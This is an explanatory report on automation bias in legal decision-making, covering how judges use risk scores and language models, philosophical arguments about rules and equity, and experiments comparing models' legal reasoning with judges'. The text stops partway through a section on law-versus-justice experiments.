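# Automation Bias and the Limits of Machine Legal Reasoning

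## What automation bias is and how courts use machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output while discounting, or not seeking, information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. It matters in law because judges, court staff and benefit officials now work with machine advice. In this report, machine advice means any score, recommendation, summary or draft that a computer system gives to a person who makes a decision. Courts and legislatures leave the decision to a person partly so that someone can catch the machine's mistakes. This protection is weaker than it appears if people tend to follow the machine.

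### The bias and its neighbours

The usual formal definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so people rely on the machine's output instead of seeking out information as they otherwise would have. This leads to two kinds of mistake.

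An error of commission means acting on wrong machine advice. Suppose a bail judge orders a defendant detained because software rated the defendant a high risk for missing court. The rating rests on one missed date two years ago, and the judge never opens a letter in the file showing that the defendant was in hospital that morning. An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a law clerk runs a brief through citation-checking software, takes the lack of warnings as approval, and passes the brief on. The judge then bases a ruling on a cited case that a higher court overruled last month.

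The bail judge might also have read the letter and trusted the score anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, calls this strong automation bias. In the weak form, which looks like ordinary negligence, people never consult contrary evidence that is easily available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give two corresponding explanations, that people overlook the signs of an error or that they believe the system's judgment is better than their own. A reminder to open the file may help a judge who skipped the letter, but it does little for one who read it and still deferred to the score.

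Automation bias is easy to confuse with anchoring, the influence of a first number on later estimates, whoever supplied it. A prosecutor's request for eight years can raise a sentence even when no computer is involved. Machine output can anchor too. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* compared detection reports that put a paper's AI content at 7% or at 87%, on the theory that the figure would fix a teacher's view before any close reading. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to present the same number to one group as a computer's and to another as a colleague's. Anchoring cannot explain any additional influence from the computer label, nor can it explain the clerk's omission, which involved no number.

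Trust in a good tool can be justified, even though the same reliance that helps on most days does harm when the tool is wrong. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, found that students with a monitoring aid in a simulated flight task missed more of the events it failed to announce, yet did better overall than students without one. So a wrong decision that followed the machine does not by itself prove bias. The test in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that reviews this research, is whether trust matches the aid's actual reliability. That test is harder to apply in court, because a litigant is owed a decision on one case, and a tool's good average record is weak evidence that it is right about a case with unusual facts.

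The opposite failure is to reject good advice, which *Trusting the Tool* calls disuse and often traces to false alarms. An override, a human decision that departs from the machine's advice, may therefore correct an error or introduce one. Counting overrides shows how often judges disagree with a tool, but not how often they were right to disagree.

### Three kinds of tool

The simplest systems apply fixed rules by computer. Programmers at an agency turn a statute or regulation into a series of steps. The program takes recorded facts, such as income, household size and dates, and produces an entitlement, a refusal or a debt. In some systems, an official confirms each result. In others, nobody checks until the person affected complains, so the real decision took place when somebody wrote the rule. Anyone the agency lets see the steps can trace them. The same inputs always give the same result,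 so a misreading of the statute is repeated in every case it touches.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance of an event, such as a person missing a court date, based on recorded facts about that person. Typical inputs are age, current charges, earlier convictions and past failures to appear. Developers weight each fact by how strongly it was associated with the event in thousands of past cases. The judge receives a number or a band (low, medium or high), sometimes with a recommendation, and makes the decision. A 20% score means that about 20 in 100 people with the same recorded facts missed court. The judge may know something else about the defendant that distinguishes them from the rest of that group.

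Language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. The user enters a question, usually with some documents, and legal products add material retrieved from a database of cases. The model then produces a research memo, a summary of the evidence, a chronology or a draft order. The judge still formally decides everything, but a judge who reads a summary instead of the record has already left the selection of facts to the software, and it is hard to tell from the summary what is missing.

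### Ways of being wrong

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present a false statement, such as a made-up case or quotation, as fact. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) collected two examples in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey of US judges. One judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question; ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) found a subtler error when they held group discussions with judges in the United Kingdom for *Interacting with AI at Work*. One participant had tested a tool on a point of law and got non-existent citations along with the correct case, summarised as holding the opposite of what the court decided. Checking that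 each case exists would catch the fake citations, but finding the wrong summary requires reading the case.

A machine can lack a fact that matters even when its calculation is sound. The hospital letter is an example of an unrecorded fact, which a judge can learn but the machine does not have as an input. Judges in the UK groups firmly believed that humans should do the fact-finding at trial for a related reason. The facts may depend on who is telling the truth, and the papers alone do not settle that.

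A machine can also err by applying a rule where an exception is due. For example, a woman might miss a 30-day appeal limit by one day because the court's own letter gave her the wrong date. Dismissing her appeal because of the limit alone would be formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule without weighing whether the result is fair. Equity means correcting a general rule where it would give an unjust result in a particular case. One UK judge said that part of the job is to notice when logic is leading to a result that looks wrong and to look for a humane way out. The participants doubted that AI could do this, but the researchers did not test it.

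The last failing is poor calibration. A tool is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A poorly calibrated tool is dangerous even with a modest error rate, because its wrong answers look like its right ones. The judge who received the reversed case called the answer dangerous because it looked so plausible to anyone who did not already know better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, suggests that fluent and assured prose may make automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly. Scores can mislead in a similar way, since the label "high risk" can stand for a probability well under 50%.

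Fixed rules and risk scores can fail mainly because of missing facts or missed exceptions, and they do not make up precedents. A language model can fail in all four ways, sometimes within one paragraph.

Whether any of these counts as an error depends on the standard, as the late appeal shows. If the woman filed on day 29 and the system logged the wrong date, the dismissal is a factual error. If the statute allows late appeals for good cause and the software didn't apply that clause, the dismissal is a legal error. If the statute has no such clause, the dismissal is lawful, though many people would still call it unjust. A committed formalist would have a serious argument that the machine made no mistake in this last version, because legislatures set deadlines and everyone should face the same one. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same answer was wrong if one grades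 it against the statute and the other against fairness.

Risk scores fit these standards badly. If a defendant with a 20% risk of disappearing does disappear, the score was not necessarily wrong, because one in five defendants with that score is expected to. An evaluator can check whether the inputs were true and whether the percentages match outcomes over many cases, but can seldom check whether the estimate was right for one person.

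### How far courts use AI

The best figures for the United States come from Jaitley and colleagues, who emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. The questionnaire listed twelve AI products, from ChatGPT to the research tools in the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. Of the 112 judges who responded, 61.6% had used at least one in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

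Judges mostly use AI for tasks other than deciding cases. Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30.0% of judges, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases. While 4.5% ticked "inform decisions", only 1.8%, or two people, ticked "make decisions", a phrase the questionnaire did not define.

The response rate was 22.3%, so the headline figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests. The researchers put that margin at about nine percentage points for a question that splits judges evenly, but it covers only random sampling error, not differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, and "a majority" is a reasonable but uncertain reading. Only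 six appeals judges replied. The list of products also left out risk scores and rule-based systems, so a magistrate who consults a risk score at every bail hearing but never uses a chatbot would count as a non-user.

Self-report has further limits. Fifteen judges who had named tools they used at work ticked "I don't use AI in my work" two questions later. Judges also answered for their staff, and while 39.8% reported that others in chambers used AI for legal research, several admitted they did not know what their clerks did. This gap in knowledge has already mattered. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026) mentions two judges who acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. A questionnaire also cannot measure automation bias by asking about it, because judges cannot report machine mistakes they did not notice.

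One judge, with a caseload of between 3,500 and 5,500, expected to miss fake cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel pointed them out. Among the judges, 45.5% said court administrators had offered no AI training, and 24.1% had no official AI policy for their own chambers.

Solovey and colleagues ran three hour-long focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. The group was too small and too senior to represent the judiciary, but the discussions show the judges' reasoning in more detail than a tick-box survey can. Several saw a use for AI in small claims, routine extensions of time and the tedious recital of facts in appeals. One worried that judges would stop going to the source documents, where browsing can reveal details that don't fit, and an error of omission can start this way. Another was certain of saving a tenth of the working day if software summarised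 the papers and suggested the right answer, though the judge would then see the machine's conclusion before forming one. A later chapter on the same groups, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, reports a further objection that thinking a result through in a human way is integral to reaching a judgment, and that a system that works by prediction does not do this.

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in (AAA-ICDR, 2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process. The system summarises the claims and evidence, the parties correct the summary, a human arbitrator approves the structure, and the system drafts an award for the arbitrator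 to revise and finalise. Letting the parties correct the summary is a real safeguard against missing or invented facts, because they know the dispute best. Only the arbitrator checks the draft award, and according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the association had published no firm guidance on how thorough that review must be. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not yet produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it.

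## Why rules and scores miss facts that matter in a single case

An arbitrator who revises a machine's draft award, or a judge who reads a risk score before setting bail, is there partly because people assume that a human being can see something in the case that the machine missed. Philosophers of law and psychologists worked out versions of that assumption long before courts had software. They also produced most of the good arguments against relying on it. In outline, the case for the human runs as follows:

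1. A rule or a score sorts cases by features that somebody chose in advance.
2. Nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter.
3. Some cases will therefore have a feature off the list that changes the right answer.
4. A person who hears the case can find that feature and see that it matters.
5. People who are free to depart from the rule or score will do so for good reasons often enough to make up for the times they do so for bad ones.

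Hardly anyone disputes that rules and scores sometimes miss facts that matter in a single case. People disagree about the last step of the argument, which a court needs before it can conclude that human overrides improve its decisions.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Aristotle described this problem in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A law has to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct, so the lawgiver settles for what holds in most cases, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. When the wording does not fit a case, Aristotle thought it right to fill the gap with what the lawgiver would have said if present, a correction he called equity. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

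When a law fits a case badly, Aristotle blamed the irregularity of human affairs, not the law or the lawgiver. If he is right, better drafting can make such cases rarer but will not eliminate them. Equity in this sense is also narrower than doing whatever seems kind. For the woman whom the court's letter misled about her appeal deadline, an equitable judge would ask whether the legislature would have excused her if it had thought of such a case. It very likely would have, though this is a guess.

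H. L. A. Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, used a rule banning vehicles from a park to explain why cases keep arising that rules do not fit. A car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates are doubtful. Hart traced the doubt to two handicaps that all rule-makers share: they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet in the park justifies keeping cars out, but not whether quiet matters more than children's enjoyment of electric toy cars, because nobody thought of toy cars. When a child brings one, somebody has to decide whether to allow it, and that decision settles part of the rule's aim as well as the meaning of "vehicle".

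A programmer who turns the ban on vehicles into software has to define "vehicle" before anyone arrives with a toy car. The definition might be an engine and at least two wheels, and the program will apply it to whatever comes through the gate. Hart counted fixing a term's meaning in advance like this as formalism, in which someone picks a few features of the plain case, treats them as necessary and sufficient, and so settles future questions "in the dark". He was writing about judges, who can at least change their approach when the toy car appears.

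Hart called the general difficulty open texture. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes it from ordinary vagueness. A rule that drivers must use headlights after dark is vague about dusk, but its drafters know this and can fix it by naming a time. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise word will become unclear when something unforeseen happens. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that passes every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. No drafter can write a definition that covers surprises of that kind, because the drafter would have to think of them first.

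In other cases the words are clear and the result is still bad. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, replying to an earlier version of Hart's argument in 1958, imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer thinks this is a poor example, because one can argue about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a passenger waiting late at night for a delayed train nods off under a sign that forbids sleeping in the station. The railway put up the sign to stop people from living there, but the passenger has broken the rule under any definition of sleep.

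A real case from 1889, *Riggs v. Palmer*, has the same form. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity but not for murder. The majority and the judge who wrote the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

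Lawyers call a rule defeasible when it can give way to exceptions that nobody can list in full beforehand. Hart's example was a promise to visit a friend. If someone falls dangerously ill and needs care that day, the illness excuses missing the visit, though no one who makes such a promise lists the possible excuses. Hart insisted that a rule with an open-ended "unless" is still a rule, and that it still binds people in ordinary cases.

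Defeasibility is the more awkward of the two problems for automation. A well-designed program might flag a toy car because it fits none of its categories, but a program that pays out inheritances would have had no reason to flag Palmer. A valid will named him, and there was no fraud, duress or incapacity. Every input was true and every step followed the statute. After 1889 a programmer could add a line to exclude killers, but somebody would then have to decide whether to exclude an heir who killed in self-defence or one who caused a fatal crash by careless driving.

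A human judge will not always make the exception either. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) found that people's readings of a rule responded to its moral purpose when conditions favoured a spontaneous judgment, and moved closer to the text when conditions favoured analysis. So even with the same facts and rule, whether a person makes the exception may depend on how the court asks for the decision.

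### The case for keeping to the rule

Someone can accept that rules miss relevant facts and still want officials to apply them as written. Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that an official follows a rule only by treating it as a reason in its own right, even when it fails to serve its purpose. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen exists because only responsible people should drive, and age is a rough guide to responsibility. The rule keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it. An official who follows the rule applies it even to the careful fifteen-year-old. One who instead checks whether each applicant is responsible is making case-by-case decisions, with the rule as a hint.

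A judge can also take a middle position, asking what would be best in this case and counting the value of a firm rule among the considerations. The late appellant might then win, because excusing people whom the court misled does little to weaken the deadline, while someone who forgot would lose. Schauer calls this rule-sensitive particularism and treats the three approaches as points on a scale, with real legal systems spread along it.

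According to Schauer, a legal system might choose strict rules to limit its officials' power. A traffic officer who may ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour decides very little, whereas one told to "ensure safe driving" decides what safe driving is, and for whom. Officials who can make exceptions can also make them badly, and Schauer argues that a society may reasonably accept some bad results in order to deny that power to judges, bureaucrats and police officers. In his view, Hart was therefore wrong to suggest that the open-ended "unless" belongs to the nature of law. A legal system can adopt it or do without it, depending on how far it trusts its officials.

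This is a serious defence of rigid rules, but it only partly covers automated ones. A program that leaves out a statute's good-cause exception applies a different rule, however strictly it does so. Rigid rules are meant to hold officials to a choice that somebody with authority, usually a legislature, has already made in public. When a programmer at a benefits agency decides how to count irregular earnings as monthly income, that choice binds claimants just as tightly, even though no legislature voted on it.

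The other great merit of rules is consistency. Hart described legal systems as a compromise between the need for rules that people can safely apply to themselves without asking an official and the need to leave open some questions that can be settled sensibly only when a concrete case comes up. The first need is strong when people have to plan. A tenant with 30 days to appeal can count the days, but cannot predict how sympathetic a judge would be to an appeal filed on day 31. Consistency is also fairer, since two appellants with the same excuse should not get different answers because they had different judges.

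Courts can make exceptions consistently, though. When an appeal court excuses the woman who relied on the court's letter and gives its reasons, later courts can follow the decision, and the exception becomes part of the rule. Hart describes English courts narrowing the rules from earlier cases by adding exceptions in this way, and the system has still produced a great many rules as definite as any statute. This depends on published reasons. If a bail judge releases a defendant because something about the case felt different, the next judge has no stated reason to follow.

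### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists met the same difficulty in prediction. In the 1950s Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, imagined a researcher whose formula gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the researcher then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate.

The formula omits broken legs because they are so rare that a sample of several hundred people may not contain one, and a statistician cannot calculate a weight without examples. The researcher can still use the fact, because it is common knowledge that people with newly broken legs stay at home. Meehl spent much of his career showing that formulas usually predict better than experts do, but he conceded that a fact like a broken leg is a reason to set the formula aside.

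Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quoted, made a more radical objection. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents with a certain background reoffend, this doesn't mean that a particular delinquent with that background has an 80% chance of reoffending. Taken strictly, this argument goes too far, because it would rule out almost any statistical estimate about a person. It has force when someone knows more about the delinquent than the background. But if the background is all that anyone knows, 80% is the best estimate available, and someone who routinely gives a different one will be less accurate over many cases.

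In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put this into simple notation. Y is the event being predicted, such as a missed court date. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts and f is the procedure that turns them into a number. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is the unrecorded facts the judge has about this defendant. The term ε is noise, meaning things that catch the judge's attention but carry little or no information, such as the judge's own tiredness.

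The formula that turns facts into a score is usually simple. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail tool, combines nine factors. Its developers apparently estimated the weights by a standard regression, then rounded them to whole numbers so that staff could add them up easily. Two defendants with the same nine entries get the same score, even if one of them was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing.

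Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish unrecorded facts (U), such as remorse, from noise (ε), such as demeanour, but the two are hard to separate in court because a judge generally has to infer remorse from demeanour. A defendant who looks at the floor may be ashamed, frightened or bored. A real signal and a worthless one can both make a judge feel they have noticed something, so a judge's confidence in an override is poor evidence that the override is right. A hospital letter is different because someone can telephone the hospital to check it.

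### A thousand defendants

A risk score can be accurate for a group but far too high for some people in it. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants the same 30% risk of missing court, and 300 of them would miss it if released. The score is perfectly calibrated for this group. But 50 of the defendants have an unrecorded fact in their favour that cuts their true risk to 2%. One has a new job beside the courthouse. Another missed an earlier court date, which raised the score, but only because the notice went to an old address. About one of these 50 would miss court, so the other 299 failures come from the remaining 950 defendants, whose true risk is about 31.5%.

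The score is only a point and a half too low for the 950, but it is fifteen times too high for the fifty. A calibration check on the whole group would miss both errors because they cancel out exactly. The developers could not easily fix this by adding the missing facts to X. Those facts vary widely among the fifty, each is too rare for anyone to estimate its weight, and next year's fifty will have different ones. A rule has the same problem when nobody can list all its exceptions.

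Suppose the court normally detains people at this level of risk. If a judge identifies the fifty and releases only them, about one will miss court. A second judge releases the same fifty and 200 of the others because they seemed sincere. If seeming sincere is unrelated to whether people appear in court, those 200 are a random draw from the 950, and about 63 of them will miss court.

Whether 63 failures are too many depends on how much the court values liberty, since the same 200 releases also free about 137 people who would have come back. One way to settle this is to use the court's own threshold. A court that detains people whose risk exceeds 25% treats one missed date as about as bad as three needless detentions, because at 25% there is one failure for every three people who return. On that scale, the results are as follows.

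| What the judge does | Released | Miss court | Return | Returns minus three times misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detains all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases only the fifty | 50 | 1 | 49 | +46 |
| Releases the fifty and 200 others | 250 | 64 | 186 | −6 |

The second judge finds every true exception and still does slightly worse than a judge who simply follows the score. The two would do equally well if the second judge made about 178 mistaken releases, or three and a half for every sound one. For a stricter court, with a threshold of 20%, the break-even point would be about 78. A court willing to release people at 32% would have no objection to the extra releases, but it would have released all 1,000 people without relying on a judge's intuition.

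The second judge might never find out. About 26% of the 250 people released miss court, compared with the 30% that the score predicted, so the judge could fairly tell colleagues that the people picked out for release do better than predicted. But all of that improvement comes from the fifty, and the other 200 do slightly worse than their score predicted.

The example favours human judgment by assuming that both judges find all fifty, but it also disadvantages it by assuming that demeanour carries no information. If the judge's impression picked out people with a true risk of 25%, the extra releases would produce 50 failures instead of 63 and would be neutral on this court's scale. Unrecorded facts can also raise a defendant's risk. A defendant with a 10% score who has just sold a house and bought a one-way ticket abroad is also a broken-leg case, and a judge who misses those facts would wrongly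 release the defendant.

### Too many broken legs

Evidence from psychology favours the pessimists on which of the two judges real people resemble. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reviewed close to 140 comparisons of expert judgment with a statistical formula, on subjects from bankruptcy to psychiatric diagnosis. Only a handful of the comparisons leaned towards the expert.

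The example closest to a courtroom comes from parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers met 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978. The parole board made final decisions in 743 of the cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers had each prisoner's record (X) and whatever else the conversation brought out (U). About a quarter of those paroled failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

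Both figures are low. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes, and Dawes and colleagues call it very modest. The comparison also covers only prisoners whom the board released, so if the interviewers correctly identified the most dangerous people and kept them in prison, the data would not show it. But the board granted parole in 84.7% of cases, which left a large group in which the ratings could have separated better risks from worse ones, and they did not.

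Parole interviewers gave their own ratings rather than correcting a formula's. A few experiments have tested correction by telling people what a formula predicts and letting them try to improve on it. In one, participants had to pick which of several baseball players had won an annual award, and were told that choosing the player whose team finished higher was right 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group reported using the rule less often and did worse, even though some of them may have remembered actual winners. An earlier study had the same result with clinicians, who were given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in questionnaire results. People probably see too many exceptions to the rule. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge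 that researchers had tried this in only a few settings, and neither task is much like a bail hearing.

The evidence against human judgment is weaker when the person knows something the formula does not. When experts and formulas had the same information, the formulas almost always predicted better. The exceptions that Dawes and colleagues discuss come from medicine, where doctors who had examined the patient predicted better than a formula that lacked some of the examination's findings. In one of these cases, involving intensive-care patients, a revised formula later outperformed the doctors. The evidence is therefore strongest against a judge who sees the same record as the tool but has a different feeling about it. It is weaker against a judge who has found a new fact, and there is little evidence about one who has also checked that fact. A court could apply this distinction by allowing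 judges to override the tool only when they can name a fact it did not use, though the parole interviews suggest that meeting someone face to face does not reliably produce such facts.

Dawes also argued that exceptions are unfair, drawing on graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The department had begun to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores. To check the cut-off, Dawes secretly passed along some applicants who fell below it but had a strength that the numbers did not reflect. No colleague noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength, so there was no good reason to prefer the weaker candidate. The same unfairness can arise in court when one defendant gets an exception because a lawyer mentioned a sick mother, while others with sick mothers say nothing.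 But a bail court, unlike a graduate school, does not have a fixed number of places, so releasing one defendant takes nothing from anyone else. Asking every defendant the same question may be a better remedy for unequal exceptions than forbidding them.

All of this research concerns predictions that can later be checked, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. No later event can show whether the war memorial belonged in the park or whether the sleeping passenger deserved a fine. The finding that formulas predict better than experts therefore does not directly support formalism in legal judgment, and someone who wants strict rules there has to rely on arguments like Schauer's. Field studies of bail judges, which a later section covers, measure human error in the predictive part of the job.

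### Does the argument reach language models?

A language model is not limited to a fixed list of nine factors, so a court could give it the whole file, including the hospital letter, the transcript and the defendant's own account. In the notation Dyevre and Shahvaroughi developed for risk scores, X would then include everything anyone wrote down, leaving only unrecorded facts in U. Rarity also matters less. The formula in Meehl's example could not use the broken leg because its data contained none, but a language model's vast training text mentions many broken legs, so the model can connect them with staying at home, much as the researcher did. The strict version of the argument, that the machine cannot respond to a fact outside its inputs, therefore applies to far fewer cases with a language model than with a score.

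A model still depends on what is in the case file. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that court cases often depend on everyday facts, such as whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. Training a model on more law or improving its search of legal databases does not supply those facts. Their paper is an argument and reports no tests, and a stronger model may overcome some of the other limits it describes, such as difficulty following the layered relations between general and special statutes. But even a stronger model will not find a letter in the file if it was never put there.

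Case files have predictable gaps. A defendant with a busy lawyer, or none, is less likely to have a supporting letter on record. A judge at a hearing can ask why the defendant missed the last court date, and the answer may supply a fact that no document contained. A court could in principle let a model ask the same question, but a system that only summarises documents does not. Working from documents also has an advantage, because it removes the defendant's face and manner, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class as noise. Some noise remains in writing, for instance when a police report describes one suspect as "evasive" and another as "nervous".

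Linna and Linna add that a judge must decide even when the facts are unclear. The burden of proof fixes in advance who loses if a fact remains unproved. Suppose the law requires a defendant to prove the reason for an absence, and the defendant claims to have been in hospital but has no letter to prove it. The judge must then treat the absence as unexplained, however plausible the story. A model that reasons from the likelier version of events has answered a different question, though its answer may read very well. Many burden-of-proof rules are unwritten, which makes them harder to give to a model as instructions.

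Even with a complete file, the model has to identify which fact matters. In a 400-page eviction appeal, for example, one line in a nurse's note might show that the tenant was under sedation on the day the notice arrived, though nobody mentions it in argument. Software that retrieves passages resembling the legal question may never find that line, because no word in the rule on deadlines would lead a search to a nurse's note. A model that reads every page might catch it, and might do so more reliably than a tired judge with forty other files. The model would then have to treat the deadline as open to an exception instead of applying it as written. Researchers can test whether models lean towards formalism at that point by giving models and judges the same cases.

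## Experiments that give the same cases to language models and to judges

Since 2025, several research teams have given language models legal problems that people, including judges, had also decided. Most of these experiments use vignettes, or short written cases. The researchers prepare versions of a vignette that differ in one detail and assign them to people at random. If people who read one version decide differently from those who read another, the detail probably influenced their decisions. The researchers then run the same versions through a model many times.

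When a vignette set a legal rule against another consideration, such as sympathy for one side, the models followed the rule more strictly than the judges did. This could mean that models miss exceptions a good judge would make, or that judges make mistakes models avoid. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing why the judges departed from the rule.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the material came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Versions of the appeal differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. Someone who applied only the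 law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment, while the judges did the opposite. According to a Tech.co press report, *Study*, the students kept to precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o over 90%. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, with little success.

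Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions. When 15 judges are compared with 16, one judge deciding differently changes that group's result by more than six percentage points. Running GPT-4o hundreds of times does not solve this problem, because it adds no judges and no cases. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture on the research, says the defendant's character influenced the judges only "at the margins".

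Posner and Saran suspect that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this argument in a column. Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, whom few people would think ready to be judges.

The comparison with students proves little, because students who lack experience of trials and witnesses can be unfit to be judges and still be right about one appeal. Whether the judges' departures were a strength depends on what prompted them. A court letter that gives the wrong deadline is a ground for equity. A war crimes defendant's likeability might properly affect the sentence, but it has no bearing on whether a conviction is legally sound. If judges treated two defendants in the same legal position differently because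 one made a better impression, that looks like an error.

But the researchers varied a detail that the law treats as irrelevant. The result therefore shows that judges respond to something they should ignore. It leaves open whether the judges or GPT-4o would have noticed a fact that deserved an exception. An experimenter could test this by adding such a fact to some versions of the case. For example, a letter from the court might have misled the defendant about the grounds of appeal, and a wise judge would take that into account while still ignoring the portrayal.

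### Which state's law governs a car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a drier problem that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is hurt in a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska and sues in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota instead has a standard, under which the court weighs factors such as where the parties live to decide which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the parties were.

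Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state 100% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models departed from the law. The judges reportedly got 52% right. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

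A score of 52% on a question with two possible answers is close to chance, but it does not show that the judges were guessing. Suppose the accident happened in Kansas in half of the Wyoming versions and in Nebraska in the other half. A judge who deliberately ignored the law and always chose the state whose law was kinder to the passenger would also be right half the time. To distinguish this from guessing, a researcher has to check whether the wrong answers tend to favor the same side. In the 2026 lecture, Posner described the judges' answers as inconsistent and mentioned factual as well as legal errors, which suggests confusion more than a shared idea of fairness.

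Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting every departure from the law as an error, but they concede that the label can be unfair. A standard gives judges discretion, so an answer that looks wrong on a quick reading of the doctrine may be a legitimate use of that discretion. This defence does not apply to the Wyoming versions, where the judge only had to know the rule and identify where the accident happened.

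The judges were at a disadvantage because a federal judge would normally have law clerks to research a technical question like this. The models had an easier task than they would in a real case, where a document such as a hospital letter may be missing from the file, because the researchers had written down every fact that mattered. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, altered sentencing vignettes from earlier research to guard against this.

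### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested cases in which a legal rule conflicts with a strong claim of fairness, which neither of the two experiments above did. Their six vignette experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

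The late appeal is a conflict of this kind, though it is not one of their vignettes. Someone who applies only the rule dismisses the appeal whether the woman forgot the deadline or the court misled her, while someone who cares only about fairness might allow it either way if her underlying case is strong. Only a person who balances the rule against fairness would treat the two excuses differently.

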